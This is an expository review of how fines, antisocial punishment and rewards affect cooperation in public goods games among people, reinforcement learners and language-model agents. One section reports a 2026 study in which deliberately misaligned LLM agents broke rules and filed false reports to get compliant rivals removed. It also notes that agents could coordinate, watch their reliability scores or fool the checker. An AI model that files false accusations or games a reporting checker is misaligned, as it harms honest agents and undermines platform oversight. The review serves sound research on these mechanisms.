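| Punishment allowed | Average level of cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Only cooperators punishing defectors | 87% |
| Anyone punishing anyone | 34% |

With all 24 strategies available, players punished cooperators about as often as defectors. Cooperation was common only where the public good was very productive and punishment was very weak. In this model, punishment mostly protects whichever behaviour is already established, much as Boyd and Richerson argued. If players gave it up, punishers would take over, so punishment persists and lowers everyone's payoff without increasing cooperation.

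Two small online experiments offered some support. People who chose the loner's income when it was available contributed less in a game they couldn't leave, and they punished high contributors more.

### Replies based on who can punish and what they know

Rand and Nowak's model relies on loners being able to leave the game and still punish those who stay. In a model that Julián García and Arne Traulsen published in 2012, loners couldn't punish cooperators but defectors could, and evolution favoured cooperation again. Whether this answers Rand and Nowak depends on whether agents who leave can still punish others. An agent that stops fishing a lake may have no way to harm those still fishing there, whereas an agent on an online platform may be able to report anyone. García and Traulsen's result also doesn't help where nobody can leave. In Rand and Nowak's compulsory version of the game, defectors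 who punished cooperators were always the most common players.

Antisocial punishers also lower their own payoffs when they punish, and other defectors can leave the punishing to them. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2017) shows that this second-order free riding, usually considered a problem for cooperators, can restore cooperation by weakening antisocial punishers.

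Podder, Righi and Pancotto (2021) argue in *Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game* that reputation and punishment together can support cooperation even when players may opt out. Players who know one another's records can refuse to cooperate with defectors while still cooperating with others, and they need fewer fines. Reputation may not be reliable, though, since it didn't keep the learners Dasgupta and Musolesi studied punishing defectors when doing so reduced their reward.

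Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, treats the punishment fund as a public resource and finds that punishment of defectors can evolve even when antisocial punishment is present. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, find that coordinated punishment emerges without any restriction on who can punish, but that antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limits how long it lasts.

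Antisocial punishment doesn't always defeat cooperation, but a model that excludes it can greatly exaggerate what punishment achieves. In Rand and Nowak's results, the difference between 87 and 34 percent comes entirely from who may punish whom.

### False reports among language-model agents

A false accusation lets an agent punish a cooperator at someone else's expense. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied language-model agents that could report one another for breaking rules. A reported agent could be removed, after which it earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds. The agents took part in three simulated environments:

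- **Social media marketing**, where agents advertise products and compete for users' votes. The rules forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
- **Chatbot services**, where two agents answer the same request and users choose the better answer.
- **A fishery**, where agents share a stock that can collapse if they take too much.

Half the agents in each group were misaligned. In the main version, the researchers had trained them on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments, then instructed them to follow the rules. These agents broke the rules much more often than the others. Nobody had trained or told them to misuse the reporting system, but in the marketing and chatbot environments they also filed many false reports against rivals that were following the rules.

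At first, any report led to automatic removal, and good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones in the marketing and chatbot environments. This means *p* and *q* in the deterrence condition were close together, so even the threat of removal gave agents little reason to follow the rules.

In the fishery, by contrast, the misaligned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. An agent competing for users gains when any rival is removed, honest or not, but an agent sharing a fish stock gains most when those who overfish are removed. The same contrast appeared earlier between Gathering, where tagging only removed a competitor, and the commons game, where tagging could also protect the apples.

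This protection broke down when the researchers told the agents to win at all costs, and false reports removed most of the fishing agents within three rounds. The main results also held for a second language model. Changing the number of competitors made no clear difference to the rate of false reporting.

### Reliability scores with escalating penalties

An obvious remedy is to check reports before acting on them. Ye and Steinhardt used a very small language model for this, because a large one would be too expensive to run on every report. Checking helped in nearly every setting, but an agent whose false report was rejected could file another. They next tried removing any agent whose report the checker rejected. This stopped persistent false reporters, but it also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake or whose accurate report the checker had rejected.

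Their preferred system keeps a reliability score for each agent. If the checker has upheld *v* of an agent's reports and rejected *f*, its score is

$$\rho=\frac{2+v}{3+v+3(1+2+\dots+f)}.$$

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. Its first false report adds three to the denominator, the second adds six and the third adds nine, so the score falls to 1/3, then 1/6, then about 0.1. Each report adds the reporter's score to a suspicion total for the accused, and the checker examines the accused only when this total reaches 2/3. A single report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check, but one from an agent with a poor record is not, unless others report the same target.

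The escalation prevents agents from hiding false reports among accurate ones. The table shows how many accurate reports an agent needs to get back to 2/3 under this system and under two simpler ones:

| False reports filed | Each counts the same as an accurate report | Each counts three times as much | Escalating penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 36 |
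| 10 | 20 | 60 | 330 |

An agent that files 300 reports can therefore make 100 of them false under the first system, 42 under the second and only 9 under the third while keeping its score at 2/3 or above. Under the third system, an agent can still offset a few false reports by filing accurate ones first, but the number of false reports it can offset grows very slowly as it files more.

To compare the systems, Ye and Steinhardt plotted the share of rule-breakers removed against the share of compliant agents removed as the rounds went by. They divided the area under this curve by the area that random removal would produce. A score of 1 is therefore no better than chance, and higher is better. With the agents trained on unrelated bad data, the scores were:

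| System | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reliability score, equal weights | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score, escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

At its best, the reliability approach removed about half as many good agents as automatic removal did for the same share of bad agents caught. The version with escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent. In eight of the 12, it also used less computation for checking than the system that checked every report. In the marketing and chatbot environments shown above, it used 24 and 37 percent less, but in the fishery it used 6 percent more.

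Removing false reporters worked best when the researchers had explicitly told the bad agents to abuse the system. It scored 3.0, 6.8 and 2.5 in the three environments, compared with 1.9, 1.8 and 2.2 for escalating penalties. But removal did worse than chance in the chatbot environment above. A platform that doesn't know what kind of agents it will face would probably do better with escalating penalties, because an agent that makes a mistake loses influence but isn't removed.

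These results are encouraging but have important limits. The mathematical argument covers one agent that keeps filing the same proportion of false reports, and agents that coordinate or watch their scores could do better. An agent could also try to fool the checker. Ye and Steinhardt measured which agents the systems removed, but did not measure whether the threat of removal made the remaining agents follow the rules.

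### What the safeguards cost

Requiring evidence lowers *q*, but it usually lowers *p* too, because a checker misses some real offences. If agents accuse everyone in every round and every accusation brings a fine, *p* and *q* are both 1 and no fine deters defection. With the same accusations, a checker that upholds 90 percent of accurate ones and 10 percent of false ones returns the four-player game to *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, where a fine just above 15 tokens is enough. But someone has to run the checker, so agents give up part of their independence from a central authority.

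Andrighetto and colleagues had 192 people play 30 rounds in fixed groups, where players could always retaliate against those who punished them. In some groups, punishers could send a message saying how much the target should contribute and why. In others, anyone who retaliated had to send a message to the person they were fining. Both kinds of message raised contributions and earnings, but combining them brought no further gain. It isn't clear that accountability for retaliating was responsible, because people also used the second kind of message to tell others how much to contribute.

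Ye and Steinhardt suggest offering small rewards for accurate reports to get more evidence, but this could backfire. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, paying punishers made other people less cooperative, and a second experiment with 668 people found that the effect persisted after participants had seen how punishers behaved. A reward given only when a check confirms the report should do less damage, since it doesn't reward false accusations that are caught, but it increases the incentive to fool the checker.

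Graduated sanctions begin with a small penalty and increase it for repeated offences. Suppose the first fine in the four-player game is 5 tokens, the second 10 and all later ones 20. A cooperator falsely accused once loses only 5. But a player that defects once keeps 7 of the 12 tokens it gained, and defecting stays profitable until the third offence. In a long game, false accusations alone can also bring a cooperator to the highest fine. If it is falsely accused in 10 percent of rounds, it can expect three accusations in 30 rounds. Penalties therefore need to fall again after good behaviour, as Ye and Steinhardt's scores recover after accurate reports.

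Another reason to start with light punishment is that defectors in some experiments responded to it but not to harsh punishment. But graduated punishment doesn't help if punishers choose the wrong targets. In the mathematical analysis in *Strict or Graduated Punishment*, neither cooperation nor punishment evolved when players punished antisocially. Ye and Steinhardt's system escalates only the loss of influence for false reports and removes confirmed rule-breakers immediately. They mention temporary suspension and reduced visibility as milder alternatives that would make mistakes less harmful but also weaken deterrence.

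Limiting retaliation protects punishers, and the 30-round experiment by Engelmann and Nikiforakis suggests that this affects earnings. The simplest way to limit retaliation is to hide who imposed each fine. But when Herrmann and colleagues did this, people who wanted revenge took it on high contributors in general. Anonymity may therefore spread retaliation to cooperators who never punished anyone.

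Preventing all responses also means that people who were fined unfairly cannot discourage unfair fines. In an experiment by Matthias Cinyabuguma and colleagues, which Andrighetto and colleagues describe, a second punishment stage reduced the punishment of high contributors. But people also used that stage to fine the wrong targets, and the group ended up no better off.

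## Rewarding cooperation compared with punishing defection

A mistaken fine reduces the group's total wealth, while a mistaken reward only transfers money to the wrong player. In the four-player game, with a fine-to-fee ratio of 3, a punisher pays 5 tokens to fine a target 15, so the group loses 20 tokens. If one player instead gives another 15 tokens, the group loses nothing and nobody has a reason to retaliate.

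The two tools affect incentives in the same way. Suppose contributors receive a reward *R* with probability *s*, and defectors receive it by mistake with probability *u*. Contributing then pays when

$$(s-u)R > g,$$

which is the deterrence condition with a reward in place of the fine. A selfish player doesn't care whether contributing brings it 15 tokens more or defecting brings it 15 less. A group can also combine the tools. A fine of 7 and a reward of 6 together outweigh the 12 tokens a player gains by defecting.

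### What each tool costs as cooperation spreads

The group pays a reward for every contribution but a fee only for every defection. The table compares fining every defector 15 tokens, at a fee of 5, with handing every contributor 15 tokens:

| Players contributing | Spent on fines | Destroyed by fees and fines | Spent on rewards | Destroyed by rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
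| 1 | 15 | 60 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 20 | 45 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

If nobody contributes, fining everyone would use up all 80 tokens the group has. If everybody contributes, the threat of a fine costs nothing, while rewards cost 60 tokens a round for as long as cooperation lasts. In general, if *c<sub>f</sub>* is the cost of imposing a fine and *c<sub>r</sub>* the cost of giving a reward, rewards are cheaper for those who pay while the share of cooperators is below

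$$\frac{c_f}{c_f+c_r}.$$

With costs of 5 and 15, this is one quarter. If giving a reward costs as little as imposing a fine, it is one half.

If each of four contributors gives 5 tokens to each of the others, 60 tokens change hands, but everyone pays 15, receives 15 and ends the round with the usual 32. A player that contributes and takes the rewards but gives none ends with 47. Under fines, a player saves nothing by refusing to punish when everyone cooperates, because there is nobody to fine. Second-order free riding is therefore most tempting under rewards when everyone cooperates, and under fines when defection is common.

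Learners that explore never stop defecting altogether, so punishers must keep paying to fine them. A learner that makes 10 percent of its choices at random still defects in about 5 percent of rounds after it has learned to contribute. At 5 tokens per fine, punishing those defections costs an average of 0.25 tokens per round, compared with 14.25 for rewarding the contributions at 15 tokens each. Even if a 15-token reward cost only 5 tokens to give, rewarding would cost 4.75 tokens per round, 19 times as much as fining.

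Rewards have another drawback with learners that already defect. A fine reaches such a learner immediately, but it can discover a reward only by trying to contribute. The Q-learner in the earlier example valued defecting at 44 and contributing at 32, and sixteen fines changed its mind. A 15-token reward raises the payoff from contributing to 47, so after *m* rewarded contributions its estimate is

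$$47-15(0.9)^m,$$

which passes 44 at the sixteenth. At 10 percent exploration, however, the learner contributes in only one round out of 20, so it needs about 320 rounds to collect sixteen rewards. It would collect sixteen fines in about 17 rounds. The difference disappears at the start of training if learners choose entirely at random, which suggests that a designer who wants to use rewards should introduce them early.

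### Switching from rewards to fines

Rewards cost little when cooperation is rare and fines cost little when it is common, so a group could start with rewards and switch to fines. *First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki, Brännström and Dieckmann, 2015) uses an evolutionary model in which an institution rewards cooperators until their share of the population passes a threshold, then punishes defectors instead. This policy established full cooperation at lower cost and under a wider range of conditions than rewards or penalties alone, both when individuals mixed freely and when they interacted only with neighbours. Rewards were good at starting cooperation and punishment at restoring it.

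A fixed budget shows why switching can work where neither tool works alone. Suppose an institution can spend 30 tokens per round in the four-player game, either dividing them among the contributors or using them to take 30 tokens in total from the defectors. A player then faces the following incentives:

| Other players contributing | Reward for contributing | Fine for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 7.5 |
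| 1 | 15 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 30 |

The incentive has to exceed the 12 tokens a player gives up by contributing. Rewards alone give two players enough reason to contribute, but a third would receive only 10 tokens. Fines alone can sustain full cooperation but can't start it, because when everyone else defects, a player loses less by paying the 7.5-token fine than by contributing. If the institution switches from rewards to fines once two players contribute, the other two have a reason to contribute as well. The institution then spends nothing as long as all four keep contributing.

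Switching from rewards to fines in this way depends on an institution that observes how many players cooperate and changes its policy for everyone at once. Independent learners would have to coordinate the switch themselves. If some switched too early, they would give up some of their own payoff to punish most of the group.

### Why experiments with people disagree

In *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007) let participants give each other rewards worth only as much as they cost the giver. These rewards raised cooperation only temporarily, as *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* notes. In *Positive interactions promote public cooperation*, Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009) let members of fixed groups spend tokens to raise or lower one another's payoffs by three times the amount spent.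 Rewards sustained contributions just as well as punishment did, and groups earned more with them. When players could both reward and punish, rewarding was associated with higher contributions and earnings, while punishing lowered earnings without raising contributions.

The broadest comparison is the 2011 meta-analysis by Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, which combined 187 effect sizes. On average, rewards raised cooperation by 0.51 standard deviations and punishments by 0.70, but the difference was not statistically significant. These figures measure only cooperation, so they leave out the earnings that fines destroy.

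The ratio of benefit to cost explains part of the disagreement. According to *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding*, Jana Vyrastekova and Daan van Soest found that rewards worked only when the recipient gained more than the giver paid. A higher ratio also makes earnings harder to interpret. If each of four players spends 4 tokens on each of the others and every 4 tokens become 12, each player pays 12 and receives 36. Each player's profit of 24 tokens is twice what they would gain if the group moved from universal defection to full contribution. Groups could therefore earn more by exchanging such rewards, even if contributions stayed the same.

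Rewards have also worked better in repeated games where players know one another. *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* explains this with a model in which future partners who see a player give a reward learn that they will benefit from cooperating with that player. Players who are seen punishing others, by contrast, risk retaliation. In both Sefton and colleagues' experiment and Vyrastekova and van Soest's, participants learned that they had received a reward but not who had given it, so givers couldn't build a reputation or expect anything in return.

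Rand and colleagues found little use for punishment once rewards were available, but third parties may be able to combine the two more successfully. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Which is the ideal sanction for cooperation?*, let third parties reward, punish or do both in a public goods experiment with 280 students. Cooperation increased greatly when third parties could do both, possibly because they had no contributions of their own to defend or earlier fines to avenge.

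### Gifts between learners

Learning agents could zap one another long before researchers let them reward one another. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) added a gifting beam to a version of the apple world where ten Q-learners already had a time-out beam. A gift was worth 1 point, the same as an apple, and the agents within range shared it equally. Each agent saw only the part of the map in front of it and couldn't tell the others apart, so it couldn't reward a particular agent for its earlier actions.

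They compared three ways to fund the gifts:

| Funding | Where the points come from | Did the apple stock collapse during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Giver pays | The giver's own reward | No, apart from a brief dip |
| Fixed budget | 40 points per episode, which the agent can only give away | Yes |
| Replenishing budget | 1 point to give away for every two apples eaten | Yes |

Agents with either kind of budget went through the same collapse as agents that couldn't give gifts, roughly between episodes 1,500 and 3,500. When gifts were deducted from the giver's own reward, the group reached its best returns by about episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes sooner than the others.

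Much of this benefit probably came from the time-out beam. Exploring agents made random gifts and lost a point for each one made while somebody was in range. They could avoid that loss by first tagging whoever stood in front of them, so they learned to aim early, before the apples ran short. During the period when other groups collapsed, they fired only about a quarter as often as agents without gifts, yet kept more rivals in time-out.

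Lupu and Precup also tested the trained agents with both beams switched off. For part of training, agents whose gifts had been deducted from their own rewards harvested more sustainably than the rest, sometimes leaving isolated apples unpicked. Lupu and Precup think gifts had encouraged this restraint. By the end of training, though, all the groups overharvested without the beams. Gifting also fell toward zero under all three kinds of funding.

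Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, proved that selfish agents should stop giving in any one-round game where givers pay. If agent *i* gives *g<sub>i</sub>* and the other *N* − 1 agents share it, gifts change agent *i*'s payoff by

$$-g_i+\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}g_j.$$

Agent *i* does better by setting its gift, *g<sub>i</sub>*, to zero, whatever the others give. No agent therefore gives anything in equilibrium, and allowing gifts creates no new equilibria. Gifts can only affect which existing equilibrium the learners reach.

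That can still help in a Stag Hunt, where cooperation is already an equilibrium. Two agents that hunt together get 2 points each, foraging always pays 1, and hunting alone brings a loss. Wang and colleagues trained Q-learners from 1,024 random starting points for each setting, with gifts worth 10 points. The share of runs that ended in joint hunting was:

| Payoff from hunting alone | Without gifts | With gifts |
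|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that gifts reduce the risk of hunting. This explanation seems incomplete, because agents choose their gifts and moves at the same time, so the recipient gets the same gift whether it hunts or forages. The effect must come mainly from how gifts change the course of learning. Even with gifts, about four runs in five ended in foraging, and in groups of four only 7.4 percent of runs reached joint hunting, compared with 5.1 percent without gifts.

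### Learning what to pay

Gifts have little effect if agents don't learn which behaviour to reward. An ordinary learner maximises its reward within an episode, but a recipient usually needs many episodes to change its behaviour. A giver therefore loses reward long before it sees any benefit, and a punisher faces the same delay.

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), each agent calculates how its payments to others affect their learning. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, a neural network that takes in the agent's observations and the others' actions and outputs a payment to each of them. Payments can be zero but not negative.

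Learning takes place in two steps. First, the agents play an episode, and recipient *j* updates its policy parameters θ<sup>j</sup> by policy gradient:

$$\hat\theta^j=\theta^j+\beta\sum_t\nabla_{\theta^j}\log\pi^j(a^j_t\mid o^j_t)\,G^j_t.$$

Here π<sup>j</sup> is the recipient's policy, *a* its action, *o* its observation and β its learning rate. *G* is its return from that step onward, which includes the payments it received, so the new policy depends on the giver's incentive function. The agents then play another episode with their updated policies. The giver measures its own return from the environment in this second episode, *J<sup>i</sup>*, and adjusts the parameters of its incentive function, η<sup>i</sup>, along the gradient

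$$\nabla_{\eta^i}J^i=\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\nabla_{\eta^i}\hat\theta^j\right)^{\!T}\nabla_{\hat\theta^j}J^i.$$

The first factor measures how a slightly different payment would have changed the recipient's update. The second measures how that change in the recipient would affect the giver. If paying more for cleaning makes the recipient clean more, and more cleaning brings the giver more apples, the giver raises its payment for cleaning.

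Yang and colleagues derived an exact result for a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting gains an agent 1 point and a partner's cooperation is worth 2. After a learning update, an agent cooperates more if its partner's reward for cooperating exceeds the reward for defecting by more than the 1 point it gains by defecting. Each agent keeps raising the reward it gives for cooperation and lowering the reward it gives for defection, so two such agents converge to mutual cooperation.

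Their proof doesn't subtract the payments from the giver's own reward. Paying would probably still be worthwhile in this game, because the giver would spend slightly more than 1 point for cooperation worth 2. In the four-player public goods game, a player who paid alone would be worse off, since it would spend more than 12 tokens for a contribution that returns 8 to it. At least two players would have to share the payment.

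In the experiments, givers incurred little or no penalty for giving rewards. Their policies were trained without this penalty, and their incentive functions were trained with it at a chosen weight, which was one ten-thousandth in the cleaning game. Yang and colleagues found that a high weight reduced all the rewards given to zero before the agents could learn what effect those rewards had. In its basic form, the method also requires the giver to know the recipients' policies and learning updates. In a decentralised version, the giver estimates the policies from observed actions, but still needs to know what the recipients observe and what rewards they receive.

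In a game called Escape Room, one agent can earn 10 points by leaving through a door if enough others give up 1 point each to pull a lever. Groups of two and three agents using the method came close to the highest possible totals of 9 and 8 points. Ordinary policy-gradient learners failed, and giving them an action that rewards other agents worked only in some runs.

In Yang and colleagues' two-agent versions of Cleanup, one agent specialised in removing waste while the other ate almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected almost as many apples as agents trained to maximise a common reward. Rewards suit this game particularly well because the group needs somebody to do an unpleasant task. In Hughes and colleagues' version, penalties from envious agents had not made cleaning attractive. The two results aren't directly comparable, however, because Yang and colleagues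 used only two agents and removed the tagging beam.

The ability to reward others can also help an agent exploit them. When Yang and colleagues paired one of their agents with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the agent rewarded its partner for cooperating but defected itself. The pair's total reward per round was close to −3, better than −4 for mutual defection but worse than −2 for mutual cooperation.

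### Acknowledgement tokens

A simpler approach lets agents reward whatever seems to have gone well for them. In a protocol called Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange, or MATE, Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, have each agent check after every step whether its situation has improved. With *V* as the agent's estimate of its future return, the test is

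$$r+\gamma V(\text{next})-V(\text{now})\ge 0.$$

If its situation hasn't worsened, the agent sends every neighbour a token worth a fixed amount, usually 1. Each neighbour then checks whether its own situation has worsened, with the token added to its reward. If it hasn't, the neighbour returns a positive token; otherwise it returns a negative one. The first agent then adds to its reward the largest token it was sent and the lowest reply it received, so one negative reply is enough to penalise it.

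The protocol changes incentives in the Coin Game, where an agent gains 1 point for taking any coin but loses 2 points when its partner takes its coin. If agents judge their situation by the current reward alone, an agent that takes its own coin sends a token, gets a positive reply and receives a token from its satisfied partner, for a total of 3. If it takes the partner's coin instead, the partner is still 1 point down after receiving the token, so it rejects the token and sends none of its own. The negative reply cancels the taker's 1 point, leaving a total of 0. The protocol thus combines rewards with a form of punishment.

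The value of a token isn't taken from the sender or anyone else. But the protocol needs very little information. Agents use only their own rewards and estimates and the messages they receive, so they don't need to know the other agents' objectives or how they learn.

Phan and colleagues ran each method 20 times and measured collective return, excluding the tokens. In the Coin Game with two and four agents, MATE clearly outperformed gifting and Yang and colleagues' method. All three did about equally well in a harvesting game with six agents. With twelve agents, the other methods improved at first and then declined as agents became more aggressive, while MATE remained stable.

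Cooperation in the four-agent Coin Game fell when one agent stopped following the protocol or when 10 percent of messages failed. In the twelve-agent harvest, neither one deviating agent nor message failure rates of up to 40 percent made a difference, probably because agents exchanged tokens only with those they could see.

The size of the token matters more. In the Coin Game, only tokens worth 1 led to high cooperation. With larger tokens, one agent often used them to reward the others for moving away, then collected the coins itself. In the harvesting game, tokens worth 4 made it more rewarding for neighbouring agents to stand still and exchange tokens than to pick apples.

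Later versions try to set the value automatically. Agents in *MEDIATE* (2024) agree on it among themselves. In *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)* (Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, 2026), agents share how much their situations have improved, adapt their tokens and penalise themselves when outcomes are unequal. With four agents, this method learned faster than the original protocol and did better on several other measures.

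### Free riding on rewards

If agents do pay for the rewards they give, they have a reason to leave the paying to others. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, analysed this problem with punishers in a one-round public goods game. Each agent can contribute, contribute and punish, defect, or stay out for a fixed income. If punishing a defector costs *k*, the incentive to contribute and punish, compared with only contributing, is

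$$-k\sum_{j\neq i}\theta^{j,D},$$

where θ<sup>j,D</sup> is the probability that agent *j* defects. This is negative whenever anyone might defect, so learners abandon punishment and then cooperation.

For an agent that gives up *k* to reward each contributor, the formula uses the probability of contributing instead of the probability of defecting. With ten agents, *k* = 0.35 and each of the others contributing 95 percent of the time, a punisher expects to give up about 0.16 per round and a rewarder about 3. When almost everyone contributes, the incentive to stop punishing is therefore small, while the incentive to stop rewarding is close to its maximum.

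Dong and colleagues' remedy is homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to associate with one another, which they model by having agents that act alike in the game learn to reward and punish alike. In the one-round model, contributors and punishers both contribute, so whichever of the two is in the minority switches to the majority's behaviour with a probability of 20 percent. Populations that start with enough punishers then remain cooperative. Homophily led to cooperation from more starting points than having punishers also fine contributors who didn't punish. But where most contributors don't punish, the same pressure works against punishment.

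In grid worlds, each agent learns one set of values for its moves and another for its incentives. At every step it can reward, punish or ignore each of the other agents, and giving an incentive reduces its own reward by a tenth of what the recipient gains or loses. A program groups agents by what they do to the shared resource, such as cleaning or harvesting it. Training then pushes each agent's incentives toward those of others in the same group, without anyone having to label actions as cooperation or defection.

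Dong and colleagues tested their homophily-based method in Harvest with ten agents and in Cleanup with up to ten. It led to stable cooperation, while the other methods either failed or fluctuated. With Yang and colleagues' method, groups of three agents learned to cooperate in Cleanup, but larger groups did less well. When Dong and colleagues removed homophily from their method, collective return dropped sharply, and the rewards that cleaners received rose and fell as agents left it to others to reward them.

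They also found that an agent shouldn't count the rewards it receives when learning which rewards to give. When agents did count them, they rewarded one another constantly, whatever they were doing, and neglected the game. This is similar to how the harvesters with large tokens became idle, and it is a danger whenever a reward gives the recipient much more than the giver loses.

As with Tang and colleagues' fixed punishment procedure, an owner could still free ride by removing homophily from one agent.

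### Learners that can both reward and punish

Dong and colleagues' agents could both reward and punish each other, and in Cleanup they came to rely on rewards. At first, some harvesters learned to reward cleaners, while others benefited without doing so. Harvesters later rewarded cleaners and also punished agents that stood beside the waste without cleaning it. In the final stage they used only rewards, with three agents eating apples and rewarding the two that cleaned.

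This is the reverse of switching from rewards to fines as cooperation spreads, but the game helps explain it. Cleaning earns nothing by itself, so a cleaner needs a continuing reason to stay at the water, and harvesters give up only a tenth of the value of each reward they send. In Harvest, rewarding restraint would mean giving rewards to almost everyone at almost every step, so agents would probably give up less by fining overharvesting.

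Neither this experiment nor Lupu and Precup's separates the effect of rewards from that of punishment. Lupu and Precup compared agents that could tag with agents that could tag and give, but had no group that could only give. Dong and colleagues let all their agents do both. The methods from 2026 don't separate the effects either, because Tang and colleagues gave their agents only fines, and Mizuno and colleagues' agents combine tokens with penalties on themselves. Direct comparisons like the one Rand and colleagues made with people therefore still seem to be rare among reinforcement learners. Results from language models, which tend to choose rewards when they have the option, don't replace such comparisons, because habits from the models' training data affect how they play.

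## Sanctions among language-model agents

An independent learner in a grid world starts out moving at random, and a fine affects it only by lowering its reward, which gradually changes its policy. A language model starts the same kind of game with tendencies learned from its training text, which probably includes accounts of public goods experiments and many discussions of fairness and free riders. Its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) usually stay fixed during the game. After each round, the researchers add a description of the round to the prompt, which the model processes before choosing again.

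A fine therefore reaches a language model as a line of text. If the model treats that line as a sign that others expect more, it may contribute more straight away, whereas the Q-learner in the earlier example needed sixteen fines. But it may keep acting as before however often it is fined, since nothing in the process makes a fined action less likely. Any effect may end when the line drops out of the prompt. An agent that sees only the last five rounds has no record in round 9 of a fine from round 3. The deterrence condition still shows which action has the higher payoff, but a language model may not choose that action.

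### Rewards and fines in early 2025

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language models choose between a community with sanctions and one without, as Gürerk and colleagues had done with people. Seven copies of the same model played for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a community and contributed up to 20 tokens. Members of the sanctioning community could then spend up to 20 more to reward or fine one another. As in the original experiment, each token spent bought a reward of 1 or a fine of 3. Agents could not send messages. They saw what the others had contributed and earned, but each agent's label changed every round.

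Deterring free-riding with fines took few tokens in this game. If all seven agents are in the sanctioning community, each contributed token returns only 1.6/7 (about 0.23) tokens to its contributor, so an agent gains 15.4 tokens by withholding all 20. If the other six each spend one token to fine that agent, it loses 18. A fully cooperative group would have to hand out about 108 tokens every round to create the same incentive with rewards.

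All the models nevertheless used rewards more than fines. People in the original experiment imposed 1.66 fines for every reward, while the highest ratio among the models was 0.88. In the table, free riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer:

| Players | Average contribution | Share choosing sanctions | Fines per reward | Share free riding | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final round) | 1.66 | – | – |
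| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% | 39.8 |

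The o1 and o3-mini models were early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that such models struggle to cooperate. This conclusion fits o1-mini best, since its agents gradually left the sanctioning community and their contributions fell to zero. The o3-mini results are less clear. At the medium reasoning setting, the model never free rode and always chose the community with sanctions. Its average contribution rose with the amount of reasoning, but at the high setting contributions swung between cooperation and defection. The high setting and o1-preview had only one run each, while the other models had five.

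Agents can fine one another often even when the ratio of fines to rewards is low. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, and rewards only move tokens around, so an agent that contributes *c* on average should earn 40 + 0.6*c* unless fees and fines destroy some of it. Llama agents should therefore have earned 51.2 tokens, but they earned 46.8. They must have lost about 4.4 tokens each per round, which corresponds to spending roughly one token on fines. If the ratio counts tokens, they also spent about 18 tokens per round on rewards, almost their entire budget. The o3-mini agents at the high setting lost 10.6 tokens per round to fees and fines, leaving them with less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

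It is also unclear whether the rewards did much to increase cooperation. GPT-4o-mini's agents spent 41 percent of their rounds in the community without sanctions, and they never contributed as little as 5 tokens there either. They seem to have contributed out of a general disposition to do so, rather than in response to how other agents treated them.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the reasons agents gave for each decision. Models whose groups became more cooperative cited the benefits of cooperation more often than those whose groups collapsed, by 63 percentage points. Models in collapsing groups more often cited game theory or the advantages of free riding. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing maximised its own payoff where nobody could enforce cooperation, which is correct for a selfish player.

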